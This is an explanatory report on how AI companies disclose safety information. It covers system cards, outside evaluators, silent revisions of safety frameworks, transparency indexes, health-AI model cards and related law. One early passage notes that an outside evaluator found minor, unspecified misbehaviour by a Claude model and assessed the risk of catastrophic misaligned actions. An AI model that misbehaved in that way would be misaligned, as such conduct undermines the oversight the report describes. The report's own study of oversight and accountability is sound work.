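AI companies sometimes have the power to edit or block what outside evaluators publish about their models. METR drafted its own summary for the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the result. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but that it made no redactions and none of their conclusions changed. This is reassuring about that review, but the public would probably never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

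Outside reviewers can still find problems that a company missed, but they cannot overrule it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. The two estimates may not conflict, since METR thought AI was probably responsible for most but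 not all of the speed-up. But Anthropic decides what the threshold means, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

Companies can also change a card after publishing it. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April and revised it a day later, removing a quotation that came from a different model and correcting the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. The company listed both changes at the front of the document.

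### Late and missing reports

All these choices assume that a card exists. In 2025 three companies released prominent models without one.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short model card on 16 April, fuller one on 28 April | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
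| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's explanation depended on a label it had chosen itself, and the public could already use the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

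OpenAI had a better case under the White House text, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. Still, GPT-4.1 was a new model that software developers were about to build into their products, and they had to wait until May for OpenAI to publish a web page with some of the model's safety scores. xAI's critics wanted to see test results, but the adviser's assurance that tests had taken place did not provide them.

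The three companies began publishing their safety reports more promptly. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5 in August 2025. In November, Google published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework with Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI published a model card with Grok 4.1. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish certain safety information, so prompt reports after that date don't show what the companies would do voluntarily.

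### Checking companies against their promises

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well the 16 signatories had kept their White House commitments. They took 30 passages from the commitments and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

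A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. The companies promised public information only in the reporting commitment, and a firm may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off, and some other signatories mostly did not build their own models. The scores measure how much of the companies' conduct the public could confirm, which is still a fair test of public promises. The White House had not set up a way to monitor those promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish an account of what they have done, perhaps after six months.

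The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. As with Responsible Care, though, the firms that joined may have differed from the rest before they joined.

Safety frameworks are supposed to contain more specific promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by adopting measures already in their peers' frameworks.

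All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to judge later whether they kept their commitments. Several measured risk relative to competitors, and SaferAI's researchers warn that this could let standards decline across the whole industry.

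These scores are harsh in some respects. They are based on the practices of old industries, though this one is very young, and the criteria come from a scheme that one of the researchers had helped propose. They also cover only what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a good document would score higher than a careful one with a thin document.

### Unannounced changes

A company can also weaken its framework after publishing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, then examined whether someone who read only the company's own account of each revision would learn what had changed. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggered it or the strength of the obligation.

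Companies had published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. These contained 392 material changes. The companies had clearly announced 140 of them and said nothing about 118. For the other 134 they had mentioned the general subject without saying what had changed or in which direction. Zhu's strict rate of silent revision counts those partial announcements as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

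- strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%
- lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

xAI accounted for the four remaining pairs and had published no explanation of any of them.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Where companies had published an account of their changes, they left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings unmentioned under the strict standard. Google DeepMind, for instance, dropped the example of a doubling in pace from its threshold for models that speed up AI research, and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI turned a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access into an optional clause about third-party evaluation, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes.

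Anthropic has often disclosed its revisions better than its peers. It published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent by the strict standard.

The exact percentages warrant caution. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of classification and the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputes, so no second person coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict rate much more than the lenient one. The strict rate also falls to 49% when changes are counted by document section instead of by individual commitment. Zhu does not claim that companies hid anything on purpose, and has no other industry to compare them with. Even so, the lenient figure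 means that the companies' own accounts gave readers no hint of three in ten material changes.

Unannounced changes also weaken audits, since an auditor working from a policy's current version won't notice that the company deleted a demanding commitment the month before. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy, which the European and Californian rules on explaining revisions don't require.

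### A standard for reporting tests

STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, sets out what a company should report about each test for chemical and biological dangers. It has six headings: the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed for comparison, and how the company interpreted the result. It comes with a three-page template.

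The bacteriophage exercise shows why the comparison matters, because its figure of 15 working days was based on graders' estimates of how long the work would take without the model. Timing a group of scientists on the same task without the model would have given a more reliable figure, although a three-week trial costs far more than an estimate. Under its interpretation heading, STREAM also calls for the kind of information Mowshowitz wanted about what result would have changed the company's mind.

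STREAM is voluntary. A company could fill in the whole template and still have run a weak test, but an expert reader could at least tell that the test was weak.

### The companies' case

AI companies published safety information well before anyone required it. OpenAI had been issuing system cards for nearly three years when California's law took effect. The law concerns catastrophic risks, but Anthropic's September card also covers political bias, conversations about eating disorders and the possible welfare of the model, none of which the law requires it to discuss.

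Companies also have a good argument for flexibility. Tests quickly become too easy for new models, as the influence-campaign result suggests, and a law that had fixed the list of tests in 2023 might now be forcing companies to spend time on questions that every model answers. Some early commitments will have proved useless. SaferAI's researchers accept that vague wording may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. These are reasons to let companies replace tests and rewrite policies, but companies should still disclose what they changed, since a complete list takes little extra work once the rewriting is done.

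Candour also exposes a company to criticism. Critics can quote Anthropic's own system card against it, while a rival that publishes six pages gives them much less to quote.

### When a voluntary claim is false

Larkspur, the invented company, had no duty to publish its 98% filter score, but once published, the score is subject to general law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It has long used this power against companies that break voluntary promises. In 2014 it charged Snapchat with deceiving users about whether their messages disappeared. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general content.

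A false score in a system card could be deceptive by the same reasoning if buyers rely on it. The consequences may be mild, though, because a first case before the FTC often ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company violates the order. State consumer laws also let attorneys general, and often customers, sue.

Securities law protects investors by prohibiting false statements that would matter to them, and it covers private share sales as well as listed companies. In the main kind of fraud claim, the person suing must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Opinions are harder to challenge than statements of fact. Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a judgment such as Anthropic's statement that a risk is "low" generally creates liability only if the speaker doesn't believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if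 it misleads by omitting facts about its basis. Loose promises carry even less legal risk, because a developer that writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause can decide not to pause without having said anything untrue.

Omissions are harder to challenge in court because the law usually distinguishes a half-truth from silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main rule against false statements to investors covers an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Larkspur's 98% figure is a half-truth because the company didn't mention that it had tested the filter on familiar requests. Its silence about the break-in probably isn't a half-truth, unless the card also claimed that testing had gone without incident.

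Consumer law gives regulators slightly more scope to penalize silence. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, the FTC decided that the manufacturer's silence was not deceptive but was unfair. But unfairness requires a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Near misses inside a laboratory and dangerous test results that a company keeps to itself do not injure customers.

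Someone also has to notice when a safety report makes a false claim. The FTC can demand a company's internal records, but it needs a reason to start looking, and outside researchers can usually test only the released model. A company's lawyers have a reason to make the next report vaguer, because a precise claim creates legal risk and leaving it out usually creates none.

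## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Each company writes its system card in its own way, which makes it hard to compare how much they disclose. In October 2023 researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they publish. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can build on, so the term covers frontier models and many smaller ones. The second edition came out in May 2024 and the third in December 2025. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores are for models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

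### How a company earns a point

The researchers call each question an indicator and sort the indicators into three domains. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 "upstream" indicators on what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use after release. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company gains as much by disclosing how much water a training run used as by disclosing how well its safeguards work.

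The team has changed how it gathers information. In 2023 it searched the web. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports covering all 100 indicators, and scored only those that did. In 2025 seven companies submitted reports, and the team wrote reports on six others that it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An AI agent built on Claude helped search for information on these six. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, so some of the public information was evidently hard to find.

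Two researchers separately score each indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its scores and can object, point to a document or disclose something new. These exchanges raised the average score by almost 10 points.

Indicator 50, for example, requires detailed disclosure about who outside the company evaluated the model before release. To earn the point, a company must name the evaluators, describe the terms (such as who controls publication of the results) and disclose any payments. The terms matter because a company may have power over what its evaluators publish, as OpenAI did when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

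The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), records that OpenAI named five outside evaluators of o3, including METR and the British government's AI Security Institute. CRFM did not give OpenAI the point for disclosing outside testing because the company had left out the terms and payments. IBM earned the point. According to CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM paid two security companies to attack some of its Granite models before release and had no control over their results. It also gave two operators of public leaderboards free early access, on terms that let IBM see its results and then keep them off the leaderboard. IBM's arrangements aren't obviously better than OpenAI's, but IBM disclosed them. It could also have earned the point by stating that no outsider had tested the model.

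Some scoring decisions are closer. OpenAI wrote that it trained o3 on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. The Index team found this too unclear to earn the point for explaining how a company acquires data. Anthropic earned that point with a similar but more specific list. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the list, which mentions paid contractors, users who had opted in and the company's own web crawler.

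### The 2025 scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The table's last column adds up the 2025 indicators on risks and on safeguards built into the model, which are closest to the subject of system cards.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Risks and safeguards, 2025 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 6 |
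| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0 |

The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about training data and safeguards before buying. An IBM researcher describes the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made" in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. The unravelling argument predicts roughly this kind of openness when buyers distrust companies that withhold information.

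IBM, however, is not a frontier developer. It estimates that training its Granite 3.0 8B model took 5.66 × 10^23 operations, about one-eighteenth of the European Union's threshold. A rival would probably learn less that is useful from IBM's figures than from equivalent figures for o3 or Gemini.

Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum were scored, though not all of them took part, and they hold five of the six places from fourth to ninth. The sixth, Microsoft, declined to participate and was not scored. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, although some members had very similar results. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators.

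OpenAI and Anthropic came top when Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, which were mostly about safety. Their lower rank in the index comes largely from the upstream domain, where each scored at most 3 points out of 34. On risks and safeguards, both are behind only IBM. The total score, which puts OpenAI 31 points below AI21 Labs, would therefore mislead a reader interested in safety. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice averaged about 11 points more than the others, but the code was too recent to explain the difference.

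### What companies keep to themselves

Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned 15% of the available points for its basic properties, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. They earned 25% on how people use their models, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' effects after release. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power their final training run used. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

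The companies earned 40% of the points on capabilities and 32% on risks. The gap is wider for test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their model, but only four published risk results. Wan and colleagues attribute this to incentives, saying that good capability scores attract customers while bad risk scores may help someone sue the company.

That explanation is plausible, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. A company earns the capability point for clearly evaluating several abilities, even if the evaluation is incomplete, but earns the risk point only if it reports results for most of the risks it lists. Anthropic and OpenAI were exceptions to the general pattern, each earning 60% of the points on risks and 25% on capabilities. Both were already publishing long system cards about dangers, but neither gave readers enough information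 to reproduce its capability tests.

### Why the average rose in 2024

The average score rose 21 points between the first two editions, soon after the researchers started asking companies directly for information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reports that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during that process. If all of that information earned points, the average score without it would have been about 41, close to the 2023 and 2025 averages.

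The companies prepared their first reports in about a month, so much of this information can't have been very expensive to collect, and they can't have regarded it as a vital secret if they released it on request. Some of it was trivial, such as confirmation that a company had not used human labour to create training data, but several companies disclosed their training compute for the first time. For 96 of the 100 indicators, at least one company earned a point, so almost nothing on the list was impossible to publish.

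But the request came with a public score, which made it more embarrassing for companies not to answer. Only willing companies replied, and five of the 19 that the team contacted did not submit a report. Those that did disclosed little about copyright, access to their data, or the people who label it. The 2024 results suggest that companies had left many questions unanswered mainly because nobody had pressed them, but were deliberately withholding answers to others.

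Security is another example. Most signatories of the White House commitments had published nothing about how they protect model weights, but eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described their protections, some for the first time because the index team had asked. The eight included Google and Anthropic, which cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

The companies' stated reasons for withholding information vary in quality. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same sentence, saying the information was proprietary. Readers can't tell from this whether disclosing any particular item would help a competitor. Google argued more specifically that its compute figure, combined with details such as parameter count and architecture, could give competitors an idea of its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. In the same reply, Google endorsed the Frontier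 Model Forum's method for measuring training compute but would not publish the result.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The average then fell by 17 points, mostly because the team scored different companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63 the year before.

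The indicators had also changed. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted versions of old ones, often stricter, and nine were unchanged. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by loosely describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company could therefore lose points while publishing the same information as before. A fall was not inevitable, though, since under the new indicators IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16.

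Mistral's 37-point fall may have several causes. In 2024 it submitted its own report on a model that anyone could download. In 2025 it submitted nothing, so the Index team wrote the report, on a model whose weights were not public. Reports written by the team earned about half as many points as those written by companies, partly because companies can add facts that outsiders can't find. Meta's 29-point fall is harder to excuse, because Meta submitted a report in both years. It never published a technical report for Llama 4, and it stopped disclosing which behaviours its model should avoid, information it had provided for Llama 2.

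In the clearest withdrawals, a company declined to answer a question in 2025 that it had answered in 2024. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its earlier model, along with estimates of energy use and carbon emissions. It gave none of these figures for its new model and also stopped disclosing the size of its training data. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, which it had identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta gave the type of chip it had used but not the number. Wan and colleagues give examples of withdrawals but not a total, so it isn't clear how much of the 6-point fall the withdrawals explain.

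Participation also fell, which changes to the questions can't directly explain. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined said it was too busy. Another argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company serving businesses, although such companies took the top three places.

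Refusing to take part can also protect a company from a bad score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and have no 2025 score, so readers of the ranking might not notice that they are missing. xAI did not submit a report, but the index still gave it a score of 14.

### Points for disclosure, not for truth or safety

The team checks whether a company has answered a question, and generally takes the answer on trust. IBM reported that it had trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. But 768 chips running continuously for 120 days would use about 2.2 million chip-hours. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as pauses or other models sharing the chips, but IBM received the points for both duration and hardware without having to explain it.

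A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe or that its developer tested it thoroughly. IBM earned all five points on risks, partly by publishing seven scores from a single test of harms such as violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information. None of the seven categories is specifically about hacking or biological weapons, the main dangers in frontier companies' safety frameworks. Relying on such a test may be reasonable for a fairly small model, but not for a frontier one. A company can even earn the point on protecting model weights by disclosing that it does nothing to protect them. This rule makes sense for measuring candour, since readers would want to know about the lack of protection.

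Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which received the record score. They say these ties did not affect the results. Outsiders can partly check this claim because the team publishes each company's answers and explains why it awarded or refused each point.

### The Partnership on AI's 2026 report

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) focuses on what companies disclose once people are using their models. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI as a nonprofit in 2016. Its members now also include universities and civil society groups, and companies and charitable foundations fund it. It is therefore closer to the industry than the university team is, and several of its corporate members make the models it assesses.

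Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports covering 13 organizations. They looked at four practices: sharing information about how people use models, supporting research into the effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing feedback from users. They then rated progress since 2025 in words, separately for the leading organizations and for the rest of the field. This method is less precise than the index, since a rating of "moderate" progress doesn't show how much anyone publishes. The summary page also lists the rest of the field's progress on usage information as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.

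The leaders had made significant progress on usage information, and the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. On incident reporting, the leaders had made moderate progress and other companies limited progress. Companies report child sexual abuse material and some security incidents, but they often overlook wider harms to users and society, and outsiders don't know how common other kinds of misuse are. This fits the index's results on usage data, where Writer earned every point, IBM 80% and Anthropic 60%, while no other company earned more than 20%.

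Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to exchange information among its members is an example. Neither the index nor the Partnership's report can measure how much information companies share this way, because both cover only what the public can read. If a company stopped publishing its figures on misuse and gave a fuller version to a regulator, its index score could fall even though a body with legal powers would know more. Customers and journalists would know less, and would have to trust the regulator to notice a problem and act on it.

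## Public registries filled in by companies: health AI and the OECD framework

The Foundation Model Transparency Index collects companies' answers and scores them. In some registries, companies instead fill in a standard form about themselves, and nobody scores the result. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) runs one such registry for medical AI products in the United States. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they manage the risks of advanced AI.

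### The coalition and its card

CHAI set up its registry to help hospitals with the early stages of buying an AI product. According to CHAI's *Case Study* (2026), 15 health systems reported spending two weeks to two months evaluating a single product. Missing documents and repeated questions to the vendor took up much of that time.

CHAI began in 2021 and is industry-run, although its members include buyers as well as sellers. Orr-Ewing (2025), its director of strategy and policy, called it "industry-led" in a slide presentation and said industry made up 75% of its membership. CHAI's *Who we are* counts 218 health systems among nearly 3,000 organizations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems, disruptors back AI nonprofit* lists Kaiser Permanente and Johns Hopkins Medicine among the founding partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also members, and charitable foundations support CHAI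 too.

CHAI and Avanade built the registry together and provided its initial funding, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*. Avanade is a joint venture between Microsoft and Accenture. Any developer can post a model card, including those that aren't CHAI members. Healthcare Dive reported at the launch that posting and reading cards were free, though CHAI might later charge for some features.

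The draft card from CHAI (2024) credits 15 contributors from outside CHAI's staff. Eight of them worked for technology companies, including Aidoc, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and the rest came mainly from hospitals and universities. Vendors therefore had a large part in choosing the questions that vendors would answer. The card has fields for:

- what the product is for, who should use it, and where they should not;
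- known risks, known biases and the level of clinical risk;
- the type of model, the training data, and how the developer monitors and updates the product;
- test results on usefulness, fairness and safety, with a description of the test data and an interpretation of each result;
- funding, published studies, and whether patients should give consent.

Each card describes a product in a particular medical use. If a company builds a tool on one of OpenAI's models to summarize patients' notes, the tool's card should name the model and version, but the registry does not provide for a card on the model itself.

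CHAI recommends that developers issue a new card when they discover a new risk or change the underlying model, and that buyers ask for an updated card every year. Because these are only recommendations, a card may be out of date, and buyers have to check when it was issued.

### What a listing shows

In early 2025 CHAI was building software to check that each card was complete and followed its instructions, and staff would review some of the results. Under that plan, nobody at CHAI would test the product. Fierce Healthcare described a listing as a CHAI "stamp of approval" for vendors that had filled in the card correctly.

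CHAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) state that CHAI does not screen cards in advance, guarantee that they are accurate or complete, or endorse the products it lists, though it reserves the right to review or remove a card. Software may still check the form when a vendor submits it, but a listing does not mean that anyone at CHAI has read the card.

Some fields contain little information. CHAI's *Dyna AI for Dynamic Health*, the entry for a tool that answers clinical questions, has dashes for regulatory status and clinical setting, which may mean that the questions don't apply or that the vendor skipped them. Nabla, which sells software that writes up medical consultations, uses the field for inappropriate settings to explain that patients must consent. This is useful, but according to its instructions the field should cover tasks, situations and patient groups for which the tool is unsuitable, and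 Nabla names no specialty, language or kind of consultation where its notes are less reliable. In Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Brain Aneurysm*, the summary limits the tool to aneurysms above 5 mm, but the field for inappropriate settings doesn't mention size.

Orr-Ewing's slides state that vendors share as much as possible "without compromising IP" (intellectual property). Each vendor decides how much that is, as AI companies do under the Seoul commitments. In CHAI's case study, Nabla's head of information security similarly argued that a company can give hospitals enough evidence to judge a product without giving away its intellectual property. Nabla had little trouble completing its card because most of the information already existed in other documents.

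The size of the registry is hard to establish from CHAI's publicity. CHAI's *Health AI "Nutrition Label" Advances* (2025) names 36 supporters, but only 19 are vendors, and 12 are health systems that mostly want to read cards. The 2026 case study explains the registry's purpose at length but not how many cards it holds. RSNA, a radiology society, does report that its own free catalogue of imaging AI held more than 230 cards for models and datasets.

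### One card, field by field

CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page uses a card from the imaging company Aidoc as its completed example for other vendors. The card, *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*, describes software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and alerts a specialist, who can then read the urgent scans first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared this version of the software in 2022. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*, Aidoc finished the card in three or four hours using documents it had already sent to the FDA.

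**Risks and biases.** Under known risks, Aidoc reminds clinicians to look at the full images and refers them to its user guide. The card's links to Aidoc's user community lead to a login page. Under known biases, Aidoc wrote "None". Later in the card, Aidoc says it had no data on the race of the patients in its test because medical image files don't record race. "None" therefore includes biases Aidoc had no means of finding, such as racial bias, as well as those it looked for.

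Aidoc gives the clinical risk level as "Low, Class II". The FDA generally uses class II for devices of moderate risk.

Aidoc used more than 10,000 scans to train, tune and validate the model. It says the exact size of its training sets is proprietary but that they may include "up to millions" of imaging studies over the product's life, so the true number could be almost anywhere between those two figures. When Aidoc presented the card in October 2024, it said most of the images dated from 2021 and 2022. The published card gives only the full range, 2015 to 2022.

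**Usefulness.** The test covered 220 scans from five US clinical sites. The software detected 96.15% of the bleeds and correctly found no bleed in 94.83% of the scans without one. Those percentages match 100 out of 104 and 110 out of 116, so the software apparently missed four bleeds and raised six false alarms. Both results are well above the 80% target. But the sample is small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%.

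Nearly half the test scans showed a bleed, far more than an ordinary hospital would see. If the real share were one in ten, the software would flag 96 of the 100 scans with a bleed and about 47 of the 900 without one in every 1,000 scans. A third of its alerts would be false, compared with 6% in the test. A hospital needs this figure to predict whether busy doctors will start ignoring alerts. Aidoc's card lists the share of alerts that are correct as one of the things the company measured, but doesn't include the result.

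**Fairness.** Aidoc found no statistically significant difference by age, sex or location. With only four missed bleeds, the test had little chance of finding one. If the software had missed four of 52 bleeds in women and none of 52 in men, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would have given a p-value of about 0.12. That is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so Aidoc could still have reported no significant difference.

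The only result under safety and reliability is the average time the software took to send an alert, which was 33.5 seconds, compared with 267.6 seconds for an earlier device. Speed matters with a brain bleed, but Aidoc measured it only for the bleeds the software found, so the average leaves out the four patients whose bleeds it missed, who faced the greatest danger.

Aidoc says in its card that it monitors its algorithms around the clock and audits them regularly. It gives no figures from the monitoring or the audits, although hospitals had been using the product for more than two years when it wrote the card.

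None of this suggests that Aidoc's product is bad, and the card is more informative than an advertisement. Because Aidoc published precise percentages and the number of scans, an expert can work out how many bleeds the product missed. A hospital administrator who reads "None", "Low" and "96.15%" would probably think better of the product than the details justify. Aidoc's evidence also rests on the FDA's review, which Nabla's product has not had. Nabla lists its regulatory approval as not applicable, yet both products appear in the same registry in the same format.

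### A federal rule on the same facts

The US health department made some of this information mandatory in a rule called HTI-1, finalized in late 2023. The rule covers predictive tools supplied as part of certified health-record software, such as a program that estimates which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Certification helps the software qualify for incentives in federal programmes, so developers have a strong reason to keep it. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), developers must provide 31 facts about each tool, covering how they built, validated and maintained it. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

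| | CHAI registry | HTI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose? | Nobody | Developers of certified health-record software, for the predictive tools they supply |
| What? | The card's fields, as fully as the vendor chooses | 31 listed facts about each tool |
| Who sees it? | Anyone | Selected users at the hospital or clinic, while the public gets a summary of risk management |
| Who checks it? | CHAI may review a card but does not verify its results | Certifiers check that the software can show the facts, without repeating the tests behind them |
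| What if it is missing or false? | CHAI may remove the card | The software can lose its certification |

The mandatory scheme therefore gives the public less to read than the voluntary one. A patient can look up Aidoc's card but usually can't see what HTI-1 requires a hospital's software supplier to disclose about a sepsis tool. The rule also leaves out many products. Aidoc's software, for example, runs separately from the health record, so HTI-1 would not normally apply unless a records company supplied it as part of certified software.

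HTI-1 handles missing information better than CHAI's card does. If a developer lacks some facts, such as results from patients outside the training data, the software must show the user that they are unavailable. The developer can't simply leave the item out, although the user still can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or can't share the result.

In December 2025 the department proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would drop these requirements. The proposal would eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). One revision would "fully remove" the AI model card requirements, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* by ONC, the office that runs the certification programme. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation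 and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

The first reason has some merit, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 facts about a prediction. But the hospital committee that decides whether to switch the tool on has more time to read them and more use for them. CHAI's 15 health systems asked vendors about validation, limitations and monitoring, and these questions overlap heavily with what HTI-1 requires. The rule had also been in effect for less than a year, which is little time to demonstrate a benefit.

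The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the requirement to a nutrition label in a February letter on the HTI-5 proposal. Nelson Mullins (2025) described the requirements as narrow but among the few federal safeguards for transparency in healthcare AI. The Regulatory Review still treated HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026.

Repeal would weaken CHAI's registry too. CHAI designed its card to help developers comply with HTI-1 and printed the relevant clause of the rule beside many of the fields. Without the rule, a records company would need some other reason to fill them in. A buyer as large as Kaiser Permanente can require a completed card in its contracts, but a rural clinic has much less bargaining power.

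### The OECD questionnaire

The OECD's scheme covers companies instead of products. It began with the Hiroshima AI Process, talks that the G7 countries started in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire, tested it in 2024 with 20 organizations from ten countries, and opened it to all developers in February 2025.

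The questionnaire has seven parts:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and securing information;
3. reporting publicly on advanced AI systems;
4. governing the organization and handling incidents;
5. marking AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin;
6. researching AI safety and ways to reduce harm to society;
7. advancing human and global interests.

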